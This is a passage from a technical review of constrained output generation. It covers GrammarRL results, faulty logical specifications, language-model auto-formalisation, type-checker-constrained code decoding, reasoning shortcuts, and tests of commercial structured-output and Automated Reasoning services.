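| Abstracts, 1 billion | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.394 |
| Abstracts, 8 billion | 0.478 | 0.512 | 0.560 |
| Names, 1 billion | 0.435 | 0.590 | 0.578 |
| Names, 8 billion | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.787 |

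GrammarRL improved accuracy in every row, but beam search on the untrained model was still better at finding names. Beam search takes about three times as much computation for each output. GrammarRL adds no computation when the model generates an output, but the designer has to train the model first and retrain it for each new grammar. Tuccio and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

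The researchers did not measure fidelity, and the training does not aim for it. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version, but the training is meant to change which outputs the model prefers. Higher fidelity would not necessarily have made the answers more accurate. In one comparison, they drew ten masked samples per input and used the reconstruction score to select among them. Correcting this selection for the distortion from masking raised accuracy from 0.430 to 0.442 on abstracts and from 0.488 to 0.511 on names, but lowered it from 0.346 to 0.302 on glosses.

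The results also depend on how the designer weights the output's probability against the reconstruction score. With the smallest model, accuracy on abstracts was 0.288 when training used only the probability and 0.309 when it used only the reconstruction score, both below the untrained model's 0.384. Giving the reconstruction score a quarter of the weight raised accuracy to 0.407, but glosses did best with three quarters. Masking ensures valid output at every setting, so the weighting affects only which valid output the model chooses.

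## Studies of whether the written rule says what was meant

A proof about a constraint layer, a solver or a token mask covers the formula that someone entered. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) give two further conditions for the outputs to follow the rule the user meant. The formula has to capture the requirement, and its symbols have to keep the meaning the user gave them. If either condition fails, a model can provably satisfy its specification and still not do what the user wanted.

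### Faulty formulas

Suppose the hospital wants exactly one of its three arrival columns (emergency, appointment and transfer) to be "yes". Of the eight possible combinations, three are valid and five are not. The table shows four mistaken versions of the rule:

| Written rule | Fault | Valid combinations permitted | Invalid combinations permitted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one column is "yes" | Too weak | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 0.60 |
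| Exactly one is "yes", and it is not transfer | Too strict | 2 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Exactly one of emergency and appointment is "yes" | Too weak and too strict | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.57 |
| Exactly one is "yes", and all three are "no" | Contradictory | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

Here the F1 score measures how well the combinations permitted by the written rule match the valid ones, where 1 is a perfect match. It does not measure how much harm a mistake causes. The second rule scores better than the first, but a generator that enforces it can never produce a record of a transferred patient. A generator trained on clean data might still produce mostly valid records under the first rule.

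A contradictory rule is the easiest fault to catch, because a solver can prove that no output satisfies it. With the other faults, the formula still works normally and every output passes the check, even though the rule doesn't match what was meant.

### Rules that a classifier has to judge

A correct formula can still fail if it contains an unreliable predicate. The haemoglobin rule compares two recorded numbers, so a program can evaluate it exactly. The rule "this image is a three" has no exact definition that a program can evaluate, so in practice a designer trains a neural classifier and encodes the rule as "the classifier's score for three is above 0.5". A hard constraint then guarantees only that the score is above 0.5, and the image may still not be a three if the classifier is wrong.

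Suppose 90% of a generator's images show a three, and the classifier accepts 99% of those and 5% of the rest. If the program returns only accepted images, the satisfaction rate for the encoded rule is 100%. However, 89.1% of all generated images are accepted threes and 0.5% are accepted images of something else, so about 0.6% of the returned images do not show a three.

Even that estimate assumes that the classifier's error rate stays the same. A generator rewarded for high scores during training may learn to produce images that the classifier wrongly scores highly, and error rates measured on ordinary images would then no longer apply. The risk is greater when the predicate is trained together with the generator, as some of the LTN-GAN's predicates are.

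The designer can still put an upper limit on the error rate by having people check a random sample of outputs. If they check 300 and all of them show a three, the true error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This evidence is useful but weaker than the proof for the haemoglobin rule, and the designer has to gather it again whenever the generator changes.

### Formulas written by language models

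Many users cannot write logical formulas themselves. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* tests whether language models can do it for them, on 18 prediction tasks with known reference formulas. The procedure has four steps:

1. The language model receives a description of the rule in ordinary English, a list of variables with their meanings, and the required format.
2. It writes the formula. The most successful format was Python code for CPMpy, a library for modelling constraints.
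3. A program checks the syntax and returns any error messages, so that the model can correct its answer.
4. The program converts the formula to a standard form and compares the combinations it permits with those permitted by the reference formula.

The researchers supplied the variables, so the model's task did not include identifying which properties mattered. A user starting from a plain description would have to do that too.

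The main comparison covered eleven open-weight models. When given detailed descriptions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did best, and its formulas had an average F1 of 0.786 across all formats. On two other problem sets, it averaged 0.963 for logic puzzles and 0.324 for combinatorial problems. The comparison did not include the strongest commercial models, so these figures are not an upper limit.

The researchers then used the best format for three models and trained predictors with the resulting formulas. A formula counts as usable here if the training worked, and as equivalent if it permits exactly the same combinations as the reference.

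| Language model | Detailed description: usable | Detailed description: equivalent | Short description: usable | Short description: equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 of 18 | 16 | 16 of 18 | 9 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 12 of 18 | 11 | 12 of 18 | 7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 11 of 18 | 10 | 12 of 18 | 6 |

Nearly all the usable formulas were equivalent to the reference when the descriptions were detailed, but only about half were when the descriptions were short. Writing a detailed description is already much of the work of writing a specification, so the user still needs to know the rule precisely.

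### Wrong formulas in a hard layer and a soft loss

The same study applied the formulas as a hard constraint, through a semantic probabilistic layer, which gives forbidden answers zero probability, and as a soft constraint, through a semantic loss with a logic weight of 1. Readers can therefore compare how a faulty specification affects each type of constraint.

Using correct formulas in the loss had little effect on accuracy. Averaged over the tasks, F1 was 0.00 to 0.02 higher than for a network with no rule. Sudoku was the main exception, with a gain of 0.11 to 0.15 over a baseline of 0.74, although most of the completed boards still broke the rules. Semantic loss is the same for all equivalent formulas, so the difference between 0.11 and 0.15 must come from variation in training. The baseline had a standard deviation of 0.10 across five runs.

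The next table shows the results for faulty formulas from short descriptions. Consistency is the share of answers that satisfy the reference rule, whatever formula the system used. Some loss values are sums of rounded differences, so they may be off by 0.01.

| Task | Fault in the formula | Layer: F1 with right and wrong rule | Loss: F1 with right and wrong rule | Layer: consistency with wrong rule | Loss: consistency with wrong rule |
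|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle about shapes | Too strict | 0.81, 0.45 | 0.80, 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Sorting photographs | Too strict and too weak | 0.87, 0.32 | 0.85, 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Adding digits | Too strict and too weak | 0.98, 0.55 | 0.98, 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Driving scenes | Too strict and too weak | 0.31, 0.03 | 0.28, 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Sorting photographs | Too weak | 0.87, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

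In the driving task, every answer from the layer satisfied the written formula, as the proof guaranteed, but broke the reference rule, which the proof did not cover.

Formulas that excluded valid answers did the most damage. The formula for the shape puzzle permitted only 2% of the valid combinations, and the layer could not return any of the others, even when the network recognised them clearly. The weak formula for sorting photographs permitted 19 times as many combinations as the reference but did little harm. Adding the layer with this formula lowered F1 by 0.07, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for equivalent formulas. The researchers suggest that the network learns from the labelled examples to avoid the extra combinations.

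The soft loss kept a higher F1 in all five cases, which supports the paper's conclusion that it tolerates faulty formulas better. Its consistency figures are less favourable, however. In the shape puzzle, the layer's answers always satisfied the reference rule because the strict formula permitted only valid combinations. With the loss, consistency fell to 0.35, below the 0.66 of a network without any rule. The labels favoured valid answers that the formula forbade, and the network's answers often matched neither the labels nor the formula.

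A mistaken rule therefore does less harm when it is soft, provided that correct data contradict it and the logic weight is moderate. In the earlier toy model, suppose 5% of patients arrive by transfer and a mistaken rule forbids transfers. With a soft rule, transfers would make up 2.5% of generated patients at λ = 1 but 0.5% at λ = 9, which is nearly as harmful as a hard rule. If the training data contain no transfers, they cannot correct the mistake.

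An equivalent formula did not guarantee a good result either. With the layer, sudoku F1 fell by 0.23 to 0.49 when the formula came from a short description, although the formulas were equivalent to the reference. Equivalent formulas can compile to different circuits, and the layer's learned parameters depend on the circuit. This may explain the fall, but the paper does not establish the cause.

### Constraints that reject valid programs

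For programming languages, the formal rules often cover less than the language itself. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, describe the problem with three sets of programs, which they call languages:

- The model language contains the programs that the language model is reasonably likely to write.
- The target language contains the programs that the task accepts, such as all valid TypeScript programs.
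- The constrained language contains the programs that the decoder permits.

A constraint is sound if it permits only programs in the target language, and complete if it permits all of them. An unsound constraint is too weak, and an incomplete one is too strict. Biagiola and colleagues argue that constraints help only when three sets of programs overlap well. They define this overlap, which they call alignment, as the number of programs in all three sets divided by the number in at least one.

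The first tests used an existing TypeScript type checker that does not support some valid features, such as calling a function before its definition appears in the file. In one problem, the model began a call to `isPalindrome`, which it would normally have defined further down. The checker blocked the name after "is", and the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is "not a number". The program compiled but gave the wrong answer. In other cases, the model repeated the same text until it ran out of time or tokens.

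The researchers compared decoding with and without the checker on HumanEval and MBPP, using six language models on the first and two on the second. In 22 of 24 settings, the models solved significantly more problems without it. The table gives the share of correct programs at the lowest sampling temperature, where the model usually picks its most probable tokens:

| Model and test | Without the checker | With the checker |
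|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters, HumanEval | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion, MBPP | 50.4% | 44.9% |
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion, HumanEval | 82.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion, MBPP | 79.5% | 70.1% |

On HumanEval, 3.5% of Qwen's attempts ran out of time or tokens, which explains only part of the ten-percentage-point drop in accuracy. Checker crashes and programs like the one with `isNaN` probably account for much of the rest.

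The checker would have rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2 wrote without it. A designer can test any constraint this way before using it, by generating outputs without the constraint and counting how many valid ones it would reject.

TOML, a simple format for configuration files, allowed a cleaner experiment because its full grammar can be enforced. The researchers asked for 100 documents and then removed harmless features from the grammar one at a time. The figures are the share of documents that exactly matched the reference:

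| Constraint | Gemma-2, 2 billion | Qwen-2.5, 32 billion | Qwen-3-Coder-Next, 80 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Full grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

With the full grammar, the smallest model gained the most because it made the most syntax errors on its own. The largest model rarely made any and gained nothing. But when the grammar banned the space before the equals sign, 97% of the largest model's attempts ran out of time or tokens. Banning comments had no effect on any model, so the harm depends on how often the model would otherwise use the forbidden feature, not on how important the feature looks to a person.

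The full grammar was complete but not sound. It accepted every valid document, but it also accepted invalid ones in which a key appeared twice. Without a constraint, Qwen-2.5 produced 102 invalid documents out of 1,000, and 66 of them had this error. The grammar could prevent only the other 36.

Designers can make the constraint more complete or train the model to stay within it. Biagiola and colleagues tried the second approach with reinforcement learning that rewarded programs the TypeScript checker accepted. On HumanEval, Qwen's accuracy with the checker rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it achieved without the checker. Gemma-2's accuracy with the checker came close to its accuracy without it, but mainly because the latter fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The training used problems from the same collections as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on new problems.

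### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also satisfy a well-written rule by giving its symbols the wrong meaning. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) showed that shortcuts are optima of the training objective, so a network can train successfully and still learn a shortcut that scores as well as the intended solution.

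*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a network receives two images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1, and must output whether the digits differ. The network first classifies each digit, and a fixed rule then compares them. The training data contain the correct answer for each pair but no labels for the individual digits.

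Suppose the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. This doesn't change whether two digits are equal, so all the answers are correct. The table compares this with two other ways of reading the images, over the four possible pairs. The last column changes the task to adding the digits.

| How the network reads the images | Digits read correctly | Correct answers to "do they differ?" | Correct sums |
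|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | All | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swaps 0 and 1 | None | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Reads everything as 0 | Half | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

More pairs of images would not help, because the swap gives the right answer for every pair. A layer that enforces the rule exactly would not help either, because the answers already follow from the digits by the rule. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) explains that shortcuts affect both exact reasoning layers and softened rules if training does not measure whether the symbols are correct.

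The mistake becomes visible when someone uses the symbols for another purpose. Suppose a car's network confuses pedestrians with red lights. The car still stops correctly, because it must stop for both. If the designer reuses the network in an emergency vehicle that may pass red lights, the vehicle could drive at a pedestrian.

In a simpler kind of shortcut, the model satisfies a rule by making sure it never applies. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) gives the example of "if P then Q", which a model can satisfy without learning Q by always predicting that P is false. The Mario generator met its rules in much the same way, by leaving out its pipes.

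Most of this research concerns networks that make predictions. A generator can also learn the wrong meanings for hidden symbols if its predicates are neural networks trained only on the rules. A generator that uses fixed formulas over recorded columns avoids this problem because it has no hidden symbols.

### Remedies for shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. In the example, labelling one image as a 1 rules out the swap. Real tasks have many more symbols, which take time to label. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that the number of labels needed grows only logarithmically in favourable cases, but that in the worst case someone has to label every ambiguous position.

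A designer can instead strengthen the rules or add a second task. Training on the sum as well as the comparison would leave only the correct reading. Takemura and colleagues give an algorithm that checks whether a set of rules permits any reading besides the intended one. If it finds k alternatives, a repair procedure removes them by adding constraints in at most k rounds. The two digits have one alternative, so one round is enough. The check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The designer must also state the intended reading for the check to work.

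The sum determines the digits only if the network processes each image separately, with the same function. A network that processes both images together could label "0, 1" as "1, 0" and still get the sum right. More generally, theoretical work reviewed by Marconato and colleagues shows that if several combinations of symbols lead to the same answer and nothing restricts the network, it can answer perfectly with arbitrarily bad symbols, even with unlimited data.

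Other methods aim to warn the user when the symbols are ambiguous. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) describes BEARS, which trains several networks and encourages them to read the same input differently. If some networks swap the digits and others do not, they agree on the answer but disagree on the digits. The user then knows not to rely on the digits, but does not know which reading is right.

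Pretrained models can supply labels more cheaply than people, but Marra and colleagues point out that these labels can also pass on the model's errors. They note that people who see a mistake can correct individual symbols, provided they understand those symbols.

### Inspecting and correcting explicit rules

Supporters of explicit rules reply that people can at least read, test and change a written formula, unlike a rule that a network has absorbed from data. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* makes this case for formulas written by language models, which it presents as an aid to experts, not a replacement for them. Marra and colleagues add that if a system still uses the rule when it runs, people can trace how the symbols led to an output. A semantic loss, which applies the rule only during training, does not allow this.

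Reading a formula is a weak way to find omissions. Given a short description of a driving task with 25 variables, gpt-oss-120b left out five and the two smaller models left out six. In a multiplication task, Qwen3 omitted 45 of 102 variables, all 45 for products that no two digits can give, such as 11 and 13. Each line of such a formula may be correct, but the missing variables can take any value. Having a program list the unused variables is more reliable than asking a person to notice them.

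If the hospital runs its rule on real records and the rule rejects legitimate transfers, the rule is too strict. Real records cannot reveal a rule that is too weak, because valid records pass both a weak rule and a correct one. To find that fault, someone has to write invalid records, such as one for a patient who arrived both as an emergency and by appointment, and check that the rule rejects them.

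The reply is strongest for rules about recorded columns, where these tests work well, and much weaker for rules about learned symbols. "If there is a red light or a pedestrian, stop" is a correct rule, but reading it would not reveal that the network confuses red lights with pedestrians. Marra and colleagues accept this limit, since a trace of the symbolic steps does not explain how the network produced the symbols. Finding the confusion requires labelled images that contain a red light or a pedestrian, but not both.

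## Reports from structured output and rule checking in commercial use

Companies that sell access to language models offer token masking as "structured output". The customer sends a schema, which lists the fields a reply must contain and the type of each value, and the provider compiles it into a grammar that restricts the reply. The reply is usually in JSON, a format that writes data as named fields. For example, the hospital could request a record with two haemoglobin numbers and an arrival field that permits only "emergency", "appointment" or "transfer". Because the arrival field holds a single value, the format itself enforces the "exactly one" rule.

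### What the providers promise

Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the current documentation for its Claude models, promises replies that are "always valid" and need no retries for schema violations. Anthropic also lists three exceptions:

- If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. The customer still pays for the tokens.
- If the reply reaches the length limit, it may stop in the middle of a record.
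- A value from a fixed list may come back with different capital letters, such as "Planned Appointment" for "Planned appointment".

A program can detect the first two exceptions by checking for a marker. The third produces no error, so the customer has to ignore capitalisation when comparing values.

The schema language Anthropic supports also lacks minimum and maximum values for numbers, limits on text length, and schemas that refer to themselves. The hospital therefore cannot require a haemoglobin level of at least 5. It cannot require the maximum to be at least the minimum either, because standard JSON Schema has no keyword for comparing two fields. A request whose schema uses an unsupported feature returns an error. Anthropic's Python library can adapt such a schema and validate the reply afterwards, but the reply can fail that check.

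A schema may be too complex even if it uses only supported features. Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields per request and stops compiling after 180 seconds. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, so 24 fields would make that part about 17 million times as large.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, similarly promises that replies from Claude and open-weight models on its Bedrock service will conform to the schema. In support of OpenAI's promise, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that a 2024 model with enforcement scored 100% on the company's own schema tests, while an older model scored less than 40%. The difference does not measure the effect of enforcement alone, because OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand complicated schemas. OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field so a program can recognise them.

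### Tests on real schemas

For *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from public code repositories, and tested six enforcement tools. The open-source tools ran with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, while OpenAI and Google's Gemini used their own models. In the table, "accepted" is the share of schemas that a tool processed without an error, and "valid" is the share of all schemas for which it then produced a valid reply.

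| Schemas | No enforcement: valid | Guidance: accepted, valid | XGrammar: accepted, valid | OpenAI: accepted, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 98%, 96% | 100%, 93% | 89%, 89% |
| GitHub, 10 to 30 fields | 65% | 90%, 86% | 91%, 79% | 30%, 29% |
| GitHub, 30 to 100 fields | 38% | 79%, 69% | 79%, 52% | 13%, 12% |
| GitHub, 100 to 500 fields | 13% | 60%, 41% | 69%, 28% | 9%, 9% |

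OpenAI rejected most of the GitHub schemas but produced valid replies for nearly all those it accepted. Gemini accepted 86% of the function calls but only 8% of the simplest GitHub schemas in the table. Geng and colleagues conclude that commercial providers support only the features they can enforce reliably.

XGrammar accepted more of the largest schemas than Guidance but produced fewer valid replies. Results from the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with documents that a correct tool must permit or block, help to explain why. XGrammar permitted invalid documents in 38 of 45 feature categories, compared with one for Guidance. However, Guidance failed to compile some schemas in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. A tool that accepts a schema without enforcing every part of it relies on the model to follow the rest, so acceptance does not guarantee a valid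 reply.

Some failures were timeouts. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to compile a schema and another 40 to generate the reply. Outlines, another open-source tool, often needed longer and produced valid replies for only 3% of the largest schemas in the table. The share of valid replies therefore depends on how often a tool returned a reply in time as well as how often its replies followed the schema.

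The test was not fully independent. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, and they published the benchmark through the same GitHub organisation as Guidance, the tool that did best overall. The commercial results date from January 2025, and providers have changed their systems since.

Enforcement did not reduce accuracy in this study. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 80.1% of GSM8K school mathematics problems without enforcement and 81.6% to 83.8% with it. On two other reasoning tasks, the tools raised accuracy by 0 to 3.3 percentage points. The schema required only one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, which left the model much more freedom than the TypeScript checker that lowered accuracy in Biagiola and colleagues' tests.

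Guidance also cut the time per token by about half, because when the schema fully determines the next piece of text, Guidance can insert it without running the model. Outlines and Llamacpp, which is also open source, took roughly twice as long per token as the model alone.

### Current models without enforcement

*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stronger model could follow schemas well enough to make enforcement unnecessary, using about 2,700 requests to extract data from web pages. The smaller Qwen3 models received the schema only in the prompt. GPT-5.6 received it through OpenAI's structured-output mode, with strict enforcement switched off.

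| Model | Enforcement | Replies that fit the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | None | 79.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | None | 83.0% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | None | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | Off | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not applied | About 97.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Applied | 99.9% |

The test produced two figures for Claude by accident. The researchers sent requests faster than Anthropic's limit of 20 new grammars per minute, so Anthropic turned away 1,459 of them. It rejected another 245, mostly because of their schemas. The test program then repeated these requests in a mode that asks for JSON without enforcing the schema. Only one of the 1,056 enforced replies was invalid, while 97.4% of the repeats were valid, a figure calculated for this reference from the published counts. Most of the repeats happened because of timing, not difficult schemas, so the gap of about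 2.5 percentage points is a rough estimate of what enforcement added.

At GPT-5.6's rate, the hospital would get about 120 invalid records in 10,000. Checking each record and retrying once would leave one or two if failures were independent, but they were concentrated in complex schemas, so more would probably remain. GPT-5.6's replies fitted the schema in 99.6% of the simplest requests and 84.4% of the most complex, although there were only 32 of the most complex requests.

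Enforcement was also least available for complex schemas. Anthropic rejected 29 of the same 32 requests, most often because the schema was too large or used an unsupported feature. Claude still produced valid replies to all 29 without enforcement. For these schemas, a customer has to rely on the model and check the result.

All these rates may be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Brach and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-nano, answer each request and discarded the requests where its reply broke the schema. The test therefore kept only schemas that at least one model could satisfy. ScrapeGraphAI, the web-scraping company behind the dataset, funded the study and employs three of the four researchers.

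### Valid format and wrong values

Some of the same researchers checked 100 of GPT-5-nano's replies against the web pages. All 100 fitted their schemas, but the researchers corrected 272 of the 858 values (31.7%), including at least one in each of 77 replies.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 21 models. Each model was given a text, a question and a schema, and was scored on how many values exactly matched the correct answer. GPT-5.4, which had the highest overall score, produced replies that fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values were right and 46.9% of the replies were entirely right. The best model for each type of source got 83.0% of values right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

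The exact comparison counts "United States" as wrong if the expected answer is "American", and gives zero to correct items in the wrong order, so some of the measured errors would do no harm in practice. Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack and included their own model, Interfaze-Beta, in the ranking. They do not mention enforcement when describing their setup, so it is unclear whether the 99.3% is due to the model or a mask.

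### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks address the content of a reply instead of its format. They leave the language model free to write what it likes and then test the finished text against a set of logical rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the process:

1. The customer uploads a document, such as a hospital's admission policy. A language model extracts variables and formal rules from it.
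2. The customer reviews the rules, with a report that links each one to the source text, and tests them on sample questions and answers.
3. In use, a language model translates each question and reply into values for the variables.
4. A reasoning program checks whether these values agree with the rules and returns a verdict, such as valid, invalid, ambiguous or too complex.

The service returns a verdict but does not block replies. The customer's program determines whether to show the reply, have it rewritten or ask the user for more information. The checks therefore enforce the encoded rules as hard constraints only if that program withholds every reply without a "valid" verdict.

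AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). This is the vendor's own claim, and "up to" makes 99% a best case.

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), who built the service, report more than 99% soundness and a near-zero rate of false positives on their benchmarks. A false positive is a reply that the system wrongly declares valid.

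This differs from the share of correct answers that the checks confirm, which is how a reader might understand the advertisement. Suppose a hospital chatbot gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the checks wrongly approve 1% of the wrong ones. One wrong answer gets through, whether the checks confirm 850 of the correct answers or only 300. But if they confirm only 300, the hospital has to withhold the other 600 correct answers or show them without confirmation. A buyer needs both rates, measured on the buyer's own policy.

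The reasoning step can be exact even when the translation before it is wrong. Suppose the hospital's policy requires a referral code for every transfer except an emergency transfer, and the chatbot writes, "She came by ambulance from another hospital, so she needs no code." The reasoning program will correctly prove that the reply follows the policy if the translation sets "emergency" to true, and that it violates the policy if the translation sets "emergency" to false. It is unclear from the reply which value is right, because ambulances also carry patients on planned transfers. AWS acknowledges that accuracy depends on this translation and on how well the customer describes each variable.

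To catch such errors, Bayless and colleagues have the system translate each text several times and check whether the versions are logically equivalent. This works when the mistake varies between attempts, but if a misleading description causes the same mistake every time, the versions will agree and the check will miss it.

The policy may also lack a variable for a relevant fact. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The checks may find this valid if no variable records whether the note is fake. Calculations with exponents, such as the body mass index, may produce a timeout or a "too complex" result.

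### What records of use can show

The ScrapeGraphAI dataset also comes from real use, drawing on about nine million requests that users of the company's software made in the middle of 2025. Overall, 93% of the replies fitted their schemas. Two schemas for Chinese shopping sites accounted for nearly five million of the requests, so Brach and colleagues kept at most five examples of each schema. Of the 93,695 requests in the resulting set, 96.5% had valid replies. The rate at which a model satisfies rules in real use thus depends on which requests customers send.

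In these records, the share of valid replies fell from 98% to 20% once schemas had seven or more levels of nesting. About 87% of the requests went to GPT-4o-mini, an older model. In the later test, GPT-5.6 reached 98.0% at the same depth, so the drop is not a fixed limit of language models, although the two sets of schemas differ. The invalid replies included refusals, truncated text and cases in which the web page had failed to load, none of which masking would have prevented.

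The dataset records the model, the schema and the running time, but not whether the provider enforced the schema, so it cannot show how much enforcement helped. Customer statements give even less detail. In Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, an executive of OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, says that agent workflows now "run reliably, every time", but gives no count of requests or failures.

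Even a log that recorded enforcement would not isolate its effect. When a customer turns on structured output, Anthropic also adds an explanation of the expected format to the prompt, so the prompt changes along with the mask. If the provider rejects a schema, the customer may simplify it, as Anthropic advises, so the log of completed requests contains easier schemas than customers first wanted. Many customers also check replies and retry, which hides failures from users of the final product.

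A provider could measure the mask's effect by switching it off for a random share of requests while keeping the model, prompt and schema the same. It would need to count rejected schemas, refusals, truncated replies and wrong values separately, because a mask cannot prevent any of them.
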